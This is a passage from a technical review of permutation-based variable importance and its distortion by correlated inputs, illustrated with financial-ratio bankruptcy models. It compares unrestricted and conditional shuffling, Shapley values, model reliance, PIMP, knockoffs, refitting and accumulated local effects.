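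This mechanism does not explain why x₁ and x₂ both rose in importance in the ten-input simulation, where they had equal effects. Hooker and Mentch offer an additional explanation. When two inputs are positively correlated, their effects on y rise and fall together. The variance of x₁ + x₂ is 0.17 if they are independent and 0.32 if their correlation is 0.9. This stronger joint signal leads the trees to split on the pair more often.

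A forest's predictions are normally too low at the top and too high at the bottom, because a leaf at the edge of the data averages the most extreme cases with less extreme ones. The extra splits also reduce this flattening by making the leaves narrower. Shuffling x₁ then moves the predictions further than shuffling x₃ does, although the two have the same coefficient. Hooker and Mentch appear to show the reduced flattening in their plots of average predictions, but they did not measure how much of the inflation it causes.

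### Neural networks vary between training runs

Neural networks have no leaves, and their errors in the empty corners follow a different pattern. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the problem in which only x₁ matters. The standard deviation across the networks' predictions grew sharply with distance from the training data. Hooker and Mentch suspect that the networks behave like high-degree polynomials, which can swing widely outside the range of the points they fit.

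This variation raises the score even if the networks are right on average. The loss is squared error, so predictions that are too high and predictions that are too low both add to it. If the networks' predictions for a group of shuffled cases have the correct mean and a standard deviation of 0.2, their average squared error on those cases is 0.2² = 0.04 higher than it would be without the variation. An irrelevant input can therefore get a positive score from almost every network, and averaging those scores will not reduce it to zero. Averaging the networks' predictions before calculating the score should work better, because errors in opposite directions then partly cancel. That would not help with the forest's error, since a forest's prediction is already an average over hundreds of trees.

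More recent work supports the view that the distortion depends on how well a model extrapolates. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, compared permutation importance with a measure that makes only small changes to an input, keeping the altered cases close to real ones. The two gave similar rankings when the fitted model extrapolated fairly reliably, but the rankings from small changes agreed better with the known answers when it extrapolated poorly.

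The evidence from real data is harder to interpret. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs, and permutation importance ranked temperature high. Temperature ranked low when they shuffled it before training a new forest. Extrapolation could explain the difference, but the new forest could also have used related inputs in place of temperature.

### What earlier forest studies tested

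Hooker and Mentch cite several earlier papers as evidence that forests favour correlated inputs, but one of these, *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007), simulated only independent inputs. It used 120 cases and five inputs, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of the inputs affected the outcome, every input's permutation importance averaged about zero, but the score of the 20-category input varied most between simulations.

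They then made the outcome depend only on the two-category input. When the probability of the outcome was 30% in one category and 70% in the other, Breiman's kind of forest ranked this input first in 93% of simulations. With probabilities of 45% and 55%, it did so in 19%, no better than picking one of the five inputs at random. An input with 20 categories allows 524,287 different two-way splits, and by chance some of them will seem to predict the outcome. Sampling the training cases with replacement makes the problem worse. The same bias could affect bankruptcy models that combine ratios with an industry code, but these results are not evidence about correlated ratios.

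In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated 12 inputs, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) repeated the design with 500 data sets of 2,000 cases each and forests of 5,000 trees.

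| Inputs | In the correlated group? | Coefficient | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | Yes | 5 | 0.82 |
| x₃ | Yes | 2 | 0.80 |
| x₄ | Yes | 0 | 0.78 |
| x₅, x₆ | No | −5 | −0.36 |
| x₇ | No | −2 | −0.15 |
| x₈ to x₁₂ | No | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient of x₄ is zero, yet x₄ is more than twice as strongly correlated with the outcome as x₅ is. All inputs have a variance of 1, so the covariance of x₄ with the outcome is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, compared with −5 for x₅. A tree considers one input at a time, and its first split cannot account for the others, so x₄ looks like an excellent predictor at that point.

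Both studies found that correlated inputs scored too high relative to their coefficients. The scores of x₃ and x₄ were most inflated when the forest considered few inputs at each split, because x₁ and x₂ were then often unavailable. When the forest considered eight inputs, x₃ and x₄ scored lower and the scores came closer to the coefficients. Nicodemus and colleagues describe the scores as lying between the results of 12 separate regressions, one for each input, and those of a single regression on all 12.

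Strobl and colleagues add that shuffling an input breaks its links to both the outcome and the other inputs, and that a positive score can reflect either break. Theorem 1 limits this argument. If a linear model gives x₄ a coefficient of zero, shuffling x₄ leaves every prediction unchanged, however closely x₄ is correlated with x₁. Breaking the link between inputs matters only if the model uses the shuffled input, and forests do use x₄ because it can serve as a proxy for the other inputs.

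When Nicodemus and colleagues set all 12 coefficients to zero, so that no input predicted the outcome, correlation raised the scores of the correlated inputs by only about 0.014, which they considered negligible. Even a small bias can matter in a significance test, however. *ShadowVIMP* (2026) reports that Boruta, a method that keeps an input if it scores higher than shuffled copies of the inputs, wrongly selected correlated inputs up to 37% of the time in a similar simulation with uninformative inputs. This was probably because the shuffled copies were no longer correlated with one another, so their scores averaged zero and were too easy to beat.

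Scaling the scores, which means dividing each one by its standard error, can reverse the ranking. This was the default in R's randomForest package when Strobl and colleagues wrote in 2007. In the simulations by Nicodemus and colleagues, scaling moved the uncorrelated inputs x₅ and x₆ to the top because the trees used them more often, which made their standard errors smaller. An analyst comparing published rankings therefore needs to know whether the scores are scaled.

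### Why correlation lowers scores in some simulations

Correlation lowered the scores in the simulations by Gregorutti and colleagues, who held each input's covariance with the outcome constant, whereas Hooker and Mentch held the coefficients constant. For two inputs with variance 1, correlation c and equal coefficients β, the covariance of each with the outcome is τ = β(1 + c), so τ and β cannot both stay the same if c rises. The table shows the importance of each input in the ideal linear predictor.

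| Held constant | Correlation | Covariance with the outcome | Coefficient | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Covariance | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Coefficient | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Coefficient | 0.9 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

As predictors become more correlated, the ideal score falls if their covariance with the outcome is held constant, but does not change if their coefficients are held constant. The increases that Hooker and Mentch found come from how random forests and neural networks learn and extrapolate.

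For most groups of financial ratios, constant covariance is probably the better description. Adding EBIT/sales to a model that already contains EBIT/assets gives the model a second source of much the same information but does not change how closely EBIT/assets is related to failure, so each ratio's score usually falls. Constant coefficients are more realistic when correlated ratios have separate effects, for instance if low liquidity and high debt each add to the risk of failure.

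### Which direction to expect

Whether a ratio's score is too high or too low depends on the type of model and on what the correlated ratios contribute. In the table, a redundant ratio's score is too low if it is below what the ratio would get without its near-duplicates. In the other two columns, a score is too high or too low relative to the ratio's effect in the true relationship.

| Model | Ratio with no effect of its own | Redundant ratios | Ratios with separate effects |
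|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, least squares | About right if the coefficients are precise | Too low if they share the weight; arbitrary for exact duplicates | About right if the coefficients are precise and the relationship is linear |
| Random forest | Too high, especially with few inputs to choose from at each split | Usually too low | Usually too high |
| Single neural network | Usually too high, by an amount that varies between runs | Depends on how the network divides its weights | Usually too high, by an amount that varies between runs |

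These simulations did not include boosted trees. The leaves of boosted trees also extend into regions without data, so a substitute ratio can probably gain importance in these models too. But a ratio that the boosted model never uses still scores exactly zero.

A larger sample helps to the extent that it fills the empty regions. At a correlation of 0.5, a few thousand firms will include a fair number of unusual combinations for the model to learn from. At 0.9 there are very few, which fits Hooker and Mentch's finding that the error remained at 5,000 cases. When an accounting identity links the ratios, extra data cannot help. No sample contains a firm whose equity and liabilities ratios sum to 1.4, so if a model uses either ratio, its permutation score will always depend on predictions for such firms, which nobody can check.

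## Explaining the model or explaining the data

A score that relies on impossible firms may still be useful, depending on what the analyst wants to know. Analysts often use a single ranking to answer three questions: which inputs the fitted model uses, which inputs hold information about failure, and which changes would make a firm less likely to fail. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) calls these algorithmic, population and causal importance.

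### Three answers for two duplicate ratios

The three answers can differ even in a simple case. Days outstanding is 365 times receivables/sales, so a data set with both ratios contains the same information twice. A model could use days outstanding and ignore receivables/sales.

If we want to know what the model uses, only days outstanding matters. Unrestricted permutation shows this, because shuffling days outstanding changes the predictions and shuffling receivables/sales does not.

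The two ratios are equally important in the data, because either one alone predicts failure as well as both do together. An analyst could reasonably call both informative or both redundant, but has no grounds for ranking one above the other. Drop-and-refit importance is zero for both, since a model trained without one ratio can use the other. Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, call importance in the data intrinsic and a particular algorithm's use of an input extrinsic. They wanted to know which facts about participants were worth collecting to predict infection in future HIV vaccine trials, and they could not have learned this from the inputs that one existing model happened to use.

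Neither the model nor the data are enough to show what would change a firm's risk. A firm that persuades its customers to pay sooner lowers both ratios and has more cash, which probably makes it safer. A firm that stops selling on credit also lowers both ratios, but it may lose so many sales that it becomes riskier. Shuffling a column cannot distinguish these two policies, because it changes the predicted risk without changing the firm.

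### The argument for breaking correlations

The main defence of unrestricted permutation is that it explains the model rather than the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) made this argument for Shapley values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, but it applies equally to permutation importance. The argument has four premises.

1. A trained model is a function. It returns a prediction for any list of numbers, whether or not a firm with those figures exists.
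2. The inputs of this function cause its output. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a firm's true characteristics from the numbers that someone feeds to the algorithm. Only those numbers need to be causes, so the argument assumes nothing about what causes bankruptcy.
3. To measure the effect of one cause, an auditor has to set its value and leave the other causes alone. Merely comparing firms with high and low values is not enough. If slow-paying customers are more common among firms with little cash, the comparison mixes the effects of both inputs.
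4. Setting an input breaks its correlation with the other inputs. This is the point of intervening, just as a randomised trial breaks the link between a patient's health and the treatment the patient receives.

It follows that the replacement value should not depend on the firm's other ratios. In the notation of causal inference, the average prediction after setting x₁ in a model with three inputs is

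E[f(X) | do(X₁ = x₁)] = E[f(x₁, X₂, X₃)]

where X₂ and X₃ keep their usual joint distribution. The ordinary conditional average, E[f(X) | X₁ = x₁], instead uses the values of X₂ and X₃ that occur among firms with that value of x₁.

A mathematical result supports the argument. Let g be the model, X′ⱼ a value of input j drawn independently of everything else, and X₋ⱼ the other inputs. The population squared-change score is

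τ′ⱼ = ½ E[ (g(X′ⱼ, X₋ⱼ) − g(X))² ]

Borgonovo and colleagues oppose unrestricted permutation, but they point out that this score is zero if and only if the model does not depend on input j. Squared changes cannot cancel, so their average is zero only if the prediction essentially never changes. The result also requires drawing the replacement independently of the other ratios. If the replacement had to be plausible given those ratios, days outstanding could never move away from the value that receivables/sales implies, and its score would be zero even though it is the only ratio the model uses.

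This guarantee covers changes in predictions, whereas permutation importance measures changes in error. For squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, Borgonovo and colleagues show that permutation importance is twice the squared-change score, but this relation can fail when the model is wrong. Suppose an overfitted model gives weight b to a ratio unrelated to failure or to the other ratios. On new firms, the ratio's real values add as much error as shuffled values do, so its permutation importance averages zero. If the ratio has a variance of 1, its squared-change score is still b². An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses a forbidden input should therefore measure the change in predictions.

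### Do impossible firms matter?

The usual objection is that a model's behaviour on impossible firms is irrelevant to decisions about real ones. A bank will never receive an application from a firm whose equity and liabilities add up to 140% of its assets. Models that agree on every firm that can exist, as the four equity and liabilities models did, will approve and reject the same applicants. On this view, a difference between their importance scores describes nothing that a lender or borrower could notice. People who make this objection agree that a model is a function, but they don't think an audit should cover every input the function accepts.

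Defenders of unrestricted permutation can reply that future inputs may not follow the old pattern. Suppose the data supplier starts leaving overdue invoices out of days outstanding but not out of receivables/sales. The two ratios disagree, and predictions change because the model uses days outstanding. If the supplier had changed receivables/sales instead, the predictions would have stayed the same. Unrestricted permutation would have revealed this difference in advance, while a method that kept the two ratios consistent would have missed it. The same applies if someone mistypes one figure, or if a manager manipulates one and forgets the other. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) say in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that permutation scores can be used to find the inputs that need precise measurement.

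This reply justifies testing some unusual inputs, but not the particular mixture that a random shuffle produces. A manager who inflates profits makes a specific change in a specific direction, and software that checks whether the accounts balance would reject many shuffled firms before they reached the model. Simulating the change directly is more informative when the concern is manipulation or a change of definition. An unrestricted shuffle is better for testing the broader question of whether the model uses an input at all.

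### Two kinds of Shapley value

Users of SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values, face the same choice. The method reveals a firm's inputs one at a time and averages how much each changes the expected prediction over all possible orders. For this it needs an expected prediction when only some inputs, S, are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest:

- The conditional version, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], uses values that are plausible given the known inputs.
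- The marginal version, E[f(x_S, X_rest)], draws the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones.

Suppose a model uses only days outstanding, and a firm's customers pay so slowly that its risk score is 10 points above average. The table shows how each version divides the 10 points.

| Order of revealing the ratios | Conditional: days outstanding | Conditional: receivables/sales | Marginal: days outstanding | Marginal: receivables/sales |
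|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days outstanding first | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Receivables/sales first | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

In the conditional version, revealing receivables/sales also reveals days outstanding, so the ratio the model ignores gets half the credit. Janzing and colleagues used a two-valued version of this example to argue that conditional values are wrong. The even split in Basu and Maji's house-price experiment arose instead because they retrained their models, which could then use both the input and its copy.

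Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who created SHAP, defined it with conditional averages in 2017 but used marginal averages as an approximation because they are much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded that marginal averages were the right quantity and that attempts to "improve" the approximation were a mistake. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland, who had made one such attempt, preferred conditional values for risk management because marginal ones rely on predictions for inputs far from the data and can be implausibly large for highly correlated inputs.

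In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that each side is right about a different task. For the first task, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

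That result was guaranteed. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of an input x with mean μ and coefficient β is β(x − μ). Setting the input to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly this amount, so no other ranking could have done better. The test confirms that marginal values describe the model, but it gives little guidance to applicants. An applicant cannot change their age, and closing a bank account may change several other inputs at once.

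The second task was to discover which genes affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and set the coefficients of the others to zero. Here the conditional ranking identified more of the 40 genes, because it also assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of near-duplicates.

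Changing the model worked about as well as changing the measure. With marginal values, an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated inputs, also recovered more of the true genes than the lasso did. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A marginal ranking can therefore be useful for learning about the data if the model gives duplicate inputs similar weight.

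Conditional values can also reveal possible proxies for a variable the model leaves out. Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal value was zero, but its correlation with the inputs gave it a nonzero conditional value. If a lender's model left out a protected characteristic, a nonzero conditional value for that characteristic would show that the inputs carry information about it, but not that the model used the characteristic itself. Checking the correlations directly could raise the same concern.

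### Reliance across equally accurate models

A single model is weak evidence about the data when other models predict equally well. Fisher and colleagues address this by first measuring one model's use of an input and then asking how much that use could vary. They define model reliance as a ratio:

MR = (expected loss with the input switched) / (expected loss with intact data)

Switching is an unrestricted shuffle averaged over all pairs of different cases. A reliance of 1 means switching does not change the loss, and 2 means it doubles it. For the six invented firms in the earlier example of Breiman's procedure, there are 30 ways to give one firm another's liabilities ratio. The model is wrong in 13 of them, or 43%, compared with 17% on the original data, so its reliance on the liabilities ratio is 2.6.

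They then consider every model of a chosen type whose loss is within a small margin of a reference model's. They call this a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on an input among the models in the set. If even the highest value is low, analysts can drop the input with little loss of accuracy, whichever good model they choose. If even the lowest value is high, every good model of that type relies heavily on the input.

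The range is wide for duplicate ratios. Suppose days outstanding and receivables/sales are both rescaled to a variance of 1, and a measure of financial distress equals their shared value plus noise with a variance of 1. Every linear model with weights b and 1 − b on the two ratios predicts equally well, with a loss of 1. Shuffling days outstanding adds 2b² to the loss, so reliance on it is 1 + 2b². If neither weight can be negative, reliance on each ratio ranges from 1 to 3. Reliance on the pair as a block is 3 in all of these models. The ranges correctly show that a good model can omit either ratio but not both.

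The upper end of a range needs more caution because it can reflect predictions for impossible firms. If negative weights are allowed, for example, b can be 10 and the reliance 201. The range also depends on the type of model and on how much extra loss the analyst accepts. Fisher and colleagues worked out how to compute the range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but described the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

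They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Since they could not inspect the formula, they looked for models that predicted the COMPAS scores well and measured how much these models relied on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did.

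Another approach defines importance in the data so that correlation does not affect it. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, ask how much accuracy would fall without an input if that input were independent of the others and its effect on the outcome were unchanged. In a linear relationship, this fall equals the squared coefficient times the input's variance, half of what unrestricted permutation measures. Unrestricted permutation can therefore be seen as an attempt to learn about the data as well as the model.

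Estimating decorrelated importance by shuffling still depends on how the model extrapolates. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, the outcome depended on a single input, and a second input was roughly three times the square of the first. The two inputs had no linear correlation, but most combinations of their values never occurred. The estimated importance was much too low, so extrapolation can reduce a score as well as inflate it.

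When inputs are exact duplicates, Verdinelli and Wasserman think the analyst should report that the importance of each cannot be estimated. Drop-and-refit importance instead gives each input zero, and a Shapley value based on prediction error gives each of d identical inputs 1/d of the total, which is close to zero when d is large. Both figures are correct by their own definitions, but readers can easily mistake them for evidence that the inputs do not matter.

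### Importance scores and permutation tests

An importance score estimates the size of an effect, whereas a permutation test uses shuffling to judge whether a result could be due to chance. The analyst assumes a null hypothesis under which the shuffle would make no systematic difference, then checks whether the real data give a more extreme result than most shuffled versions. The null hypothesis depends on what the analyst shuffles. In the table, Y is the outcome, Xⱼ is the input of interest and Z is all the other inputs.

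| What the analyst shuffles | Null hypothesis | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| One input, freely | The input is independent of the outcome and the other inputs taken together | P(Y, Xⱼ, Z) = P(Y, Z) P(Xⱼ) |
| One input, among cases with the same values of the others | The input is independent of the outcome once the other inputs are known | P(Y, Xⱼ given Z) = P(Y given Z) P(Xⱼ given Z) |
| The outcome | The outcome is independent of all the inputs | P(Y, Xⱼ, Z) = P(Y) P(Xⱼ, Z) |

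Strobl and colleagues pointed out that correlation between inputs is enough to make the null hypothesis of the free shuffle false. Suppose neither days outstanding nor receivables/sales is related to failure, and a model rescales both to a variance of 1, then adds the first to the average risk and subtracts the second. The two terms cancel for every real firm, so the model correctly predicts the average risk. After a free shuffle of days outstanding, they no longer cancel, and the squared error rises by about 2. The test correctly rejects its null hypothesis, because days outstanding is not independent of receivables/sales, but the rejection is not evidence that either ratio predicts failure.

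The conditional shuffle tests whether an input adds information beyond the other inputs. Strobl and colleagues give the example of hospitals where complications after surgery seemed to go with higher death rates. Hospitals with sicker patients had more complications and more deaths, and the association disappeared among patients with similar severity. A test that shuffles the complication rate freely would reject its null hypothesis, whereas a conditional test should not. A conditional test can never reject for an input that exactly duplicates another, even if that input predicts failure perfectly. Firms with the same receivables/sales also have the same days outstanding, so shuffling days outstanding among them changes nothing.

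Shuffling the outcome keeps all the correlations between inputs intact. This is the basis of PIMP, short for "permutation importance", a method by André Altmann and colleagues that corrects importance scores for bias. The analyst shuffles the failure labels across firms, trains a new model on the shuffled data and records every ratio's importance, then repeats this many times. The results show how large each ratio's score tends to be when nothing predicts failure. With N shuffles, the p-value is

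p = (1 + number of shuffles that give a higher score than the real data) / (1 + N)

*Detection of independent associations in a large epidemiologic dataset* used 999 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.001. Because each shuffle requires a new model, Altmann and colleagues proposed running fewer shuffles and fitting a standard probability distribution to the scores. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* fitted a normal distribution.

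PIMP compares each input's importance score with the scores that same input gets by chance. This is useful when some inputs get high or variable scores for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as can happen with inputs that have many categories. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a review of explanation methods, reports that researchers have used PIMP with gradient-boosted trees to predict financial distress.

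However, PIMP does not test whether a ratio adds anything to the others. The epidemiological study described its null hypothesis as no association between one particular input and the outcome, but shuffling the outcome removes every input's association. In bankruptcy data, the hypothesis that no input is associated with the outcome is almost certainly false, since some ratios do predict failure. A ratio with no effect of its own can then get a significant score because the trees split on it in place of a correlated one. If a forest splits about equally often on days outstanding and receivables/sales, both can pass the test, although deleting either one would not reduce accuracy.

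## Conditional, grouped and refitted measures

To avoid creating impossible firms, an analyst can limit the shuffle to plausible values, train a new model without the ratio, move the ratio only by small steps, or shuffle related ratios as a block. These methods can give very different scores. In the earlier example of two ratios with coefficients of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, unrestricted permutation gave each ratio an importance of 0.5. The alternatives give scores from 0.0475 for one ratio to 1.9 for the pair.

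### Shuffling among similar firms

Conditional permutation gives a firm only values that are plausible given its other ratios. In the example, x₁ has a variance of 1 across all firms, but only 1 − ρ² = 0.19 among firms with the same x₂. If two of these firms exchange their values of x₁, the average squared change is 2 × 0.19. The importance of x₁ is therefore

2b²(1 − ρ²) = 2 × 0.25 × 0.19 = 0.095

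Few firms have exactly the same x₂, so in practice analysts shuffle x₁ within bins of x₂. If they split the firms into two bins at the median of x₂, the score is 0.24, because firms in the same bin can still have very different values of x₂. With ten bins of equal size, the score falls to 0.11.

Strobl and colleagues take the bins from the forest itself, in four steps:

1. Choose the inputs to hold roughly constant. In their simulation, these were all inputs with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the input of interest.
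2. In each tree, collect every cutpoint on those inputs and extend it across the whole data set, so that the cutpoints form a grid.
3. Shuffle the input of interest among the tree's out-of-bag cases, but only within each cell of the grid.
4. Measure the rise in the tree's error, and average it over all trees.

Suppose a tree splits liabilities/assets at 0.6 and 0.8. A firm with a liabilities ratio of 0.62 can then receive an equity ratio only from firms between those cutpoints, whose equity ratios lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The two ratios may still sum to 0.83 instead of 1, but they can no longer sum to 1.5.

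The method is harder to use when a ratio has many correlates. Five correlated ratios with three cutpoints each make a grid of 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, so 2,000 firms would average about two per cell, and many would have no other firm to exchange values with. Strobl and colleagues did not find this to be a serious problem in their simulations, partly because each tree splits on only some of the inputs. Zhu and Apley point out that wider bins, which hold several firms, may again require the model to extrapolate.

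In the 12-input simulation, conditional permutation gave the correlated inputs x₁ and x₂ about the same importance as the uncorrelated x₅ and x₆, whose coefficients are the same size. It also lowered the scores of x₃ and x₄, but they were still too high for their coefficients. Strobl and colleagues concluded that the method reflects the coefficients better than an unrestricted shuffle does.

However, a fully conditional score should not make x₁ and x₅ equal. Once the other three inputs in its group are known, x₁ has only 13% of its variance left, so its score in the true formula is 13% of the score of x₅. The near tie probably came from a coarse grid and the forest's bias toward correlated inputs. When Nicodemus and colleagues grew larger trees, x₅ and x₆ scored above x₁ and x₂ with three or eight candidate inputs at each split. They called this inflation, but a fully conditional score should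 produce this order.

Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, found several faults in the original software. The software used a significance test to choose which inputs to hold constant, so in large samples it included inputs with trivial correlations. For continuous inputs, the test detected only linear relations and could miss a perfect U-shaped one. The scores also varied too much between simulated data sets. Their new version chooses the inputs separately for each tree, after using that tree's cutpoints to turn every input into categories. It was more than ten times as fast as the original on a data set of 310 protein fragments.

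Debeer and Strobl also treat the significance threshold as the analyst's choice. At one extreme, the software holds nothing constant and the result is ordinary permutation importance. With a looser threshold, it holds more inputs constant and the score moves towards the fully conditional one. Two studies that both report "conditional importance" may therefore have measured different things.

### Shuffling only what the other ratios cannot predict

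Regression can replace bins. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a method that predicts an input from all the others, then replaces each case's value with its own prediction plus a residual drawn from another case. This works if the residuals have the same distribution whatever the other inputs are, as they do when the inputs are jointly normal. Financial ratios often break this condition. If returns vary much more among heavily indebted firms than among sound ones, a sound firm can receive a residual from an indebted one that gives it a return of −60%.

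Borgonovo and colleagues reduce this problem by converting the ratios to a normal scale first:

1. Replace each value of every ratio with the standard normal value at the same percentile. A firm at the median gets 0, and a firm at the 84th percentile gets 1.
2. Use a flexible regression to predict the normal score of the ratio of interest from the normal scores of the other ratios.
3. Calculate each firm's residual and shuffle the residuals across firms.
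4. Add the shuffled residual to the firm's prediction to get its new normal score.
5. Convert the new score back to the value of the ratio at that percentile. Then run the model and measure the rise in error as usual.

In the two-ratio example, a firm with an x₂ score of 1 has a predicted x₁ score of 0.9. If it receives a residual of 0.5, its new score is 1.4. That score is at the 92nd percentile, so the firm gets the x₁ value at the 92nd percentile of real firms. The new value therefore always lies within the observed range.

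Borgonovo and colleagues proved that the altered cases follow the same joint distribution as the real ones if the inputs have a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores are jointly normal, although the original ratios can have any distributions. Ratios linked by an identity such as EBIT/assets = EBIT/sales × sales/assets generally do not meet this condition. A flexible regression may learn the identity approximately, but its errors become residuals, and shuffling them creates firms that break the identity slightly.

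A test of the method used Hooker and Mentch's ten-input formula, with 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions. When the correlation between x₁ and x₂ rises from 0 to 0.9, the correct conditional importance of each falls from 0.167 to 0.033. This puts x₁ slightly below x₇, whose coefficient is half as large. The estimates nearly matched the correct values for a linear regression and a neural network, but varied more for a random forest.

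The effect was much larger in a linear regression of Boston house values that included products of pairs of inputs. Unrestricted permutation gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220. The variance of house values was only 84, so shuffling made the predictions far worse than guessing the average for every case. With the normal-score procedure, the importance was 0.72. The importance changed much less for a random forest trained on the same data, probably because the forest's predictions are averages of observed house values and can't fall outside their range.

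Borgonovo and colleagues also used knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the inputs made without using the outcome. Swapping any input with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of the inputs and knockoffs unchanged. Statisticians invented knockoffs to limit false discoveries when selecting inputs, by comparing each input with its knockoff. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes a related test by Watson and Wright of whether a set of inputs improves predictions beyond other chosen inputs.

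To measure importance with knockoffs, the analyst replaces a column with its knockoff copy and records the rise in error. In the two-ratio example, knockoffs that differ from the originals as much as the definition allows give each ratio a score of 0.10. But an exact copy of the column also satisfies the definition and gives a score of zero, so the result depends on how the software builds the knockoffs. In the Boston regression, knockoffs lowered the importance of land zoning only to 54.

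### Training a new model

Drop-and-refit importance needs no replacement values. The analyst deletes the ratio, trains a new model on the rest and measures how much the error rises. In the example, the new model gives x₂ a coefficient of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, because x₂ now also stands in for x₁. The predictions lose only 0.5(x₁ − 0.9x₂), so the average squared error rises by

b²(1 − ρ²) = 0.25 × 0.19 = 0.0475

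This is half the conditional permutation score. The new model in effect uses the best guess of x₁, while a conditional shuffle uses a random plausible value, which doubles the increase in error.

Hooker and Mentch generalise these results in their Theorem 2, which covers least-squares models whose inputs are linearly related. Let vⱼ be the variance of input j that remains after predicting it from the other inputs. If every score is an average rise in squared error, then in large samples

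Conditional permutation: Iⱼ = 2β̂ⱼ²vⱼ

Drop-and-refit: Iⱼ = β̂ⱼ²vⱼ

Unrestricted permutation has the same formula as conditional permutation, but with the input's full variance in place of vⱼ.

In permute-and-refit, the analyst shuffles the column, trains a new model on the altered data and tests it on intact data. This keeps the number of columns the same, which makes the comparison fairer, because deleting a column from a forest changes how often the remaining inputs are available at each split. The preprint reports a permute-and-refit score twice the drop-and-refit score, but this appears to be a mistake. Training gives the shuffled column a coefficient close to zero, so the new model predicts almost exactly as a model without the column would, and the permute-and-refit score is also about 0.0475.

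Hooker and Mentch compared the conditional and refitted scores on simulated data sets of 200 cases. The measures agreed on the order of the inputs for forests, neural networks and linear regressions, and all ranked x₁ and x₂ lower when the two were correlated. In a linear model, an analyst can undo this reduction by dividing an input's score by the share of its variance that the other inputs don't explain, which gives 0.095/0.19 = 0.5 here. For near-duplicate inputs, both numbers in this division are tiny and noisy.

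In Hooker and Mentch's bicycle-rental forest, many inputs had similar ranks under ordinary out-of-bag permutation and permute-and-refit. The clearest exception was temperature, which ranked high under the first method and low under the second. Hooker and Mentch warn that an analyst who selected inputs by the out-of-bag ranking might have kept temperature instead of the year, possibly harming the later analysis.

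The same data set includes a "feels like" temperature, which Zhu and Apley used in their own analysis. It was probably among that forest's 14 inputs, in which case it is the obvious substitute for the measured temperature.

Refitting takes a lot of computation. With du Jardin's 41 ratios, the analyst has to train 41 additional models to test each ratio, and another 820 to test every pair. Two training runs can also differ by more than the effect of one redundant ratio, so some scores will be negative by chance unless the analyst averages over several runs. The score also does not measure how much the existing model relies on a ratio, because it depends on a new model trained without that ratio.

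Conditional permutation keeps the original model but also requires a model of how the inputs are related. Hooker and colleagues state this requirement in the title of their revised paper, "Variable Importance Requires at least One More Model".

### Moving a ratio in small steps

Zhu and Apley dispute both the need for another model and the low scores that conditional methods give. Suppose a third ratio is independent of x₁ and x₂, also has a variance of 1, and has a coefficient of 0.25. Its conditional permutation score is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, which is higher than the 0.095 for x₁, even though an equal change in x₁ moves the prediction twice as far. Zhu and Apley consider this understatement of x₁'s importance as serious a problem as extrapolation.

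One measure of a ratio's importance uses accumulated local effects (ALE). The analyst divides the ratio's range into intervals with about the same number of firms in each. If an interval of liabilities/assets runs from 0.60 to 0.64, the analyst calculates the model's prediction for each firm in it at 0.60 and at 0.64, holding the firm's other ratios fixed, and takes the difference. The analyst then averages the differences within each interval. The running total of these averages, from the lowest interval to the highest, forms a curve. The variance of the curve across firms is the ratio's main-effect score.

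For a linear model and a ratio with a variance of 1, the curve is a straight line and the score is b². In the example this is 0.25, whatever the correlation. The score measures changes in predictions and does not use the outcomes.

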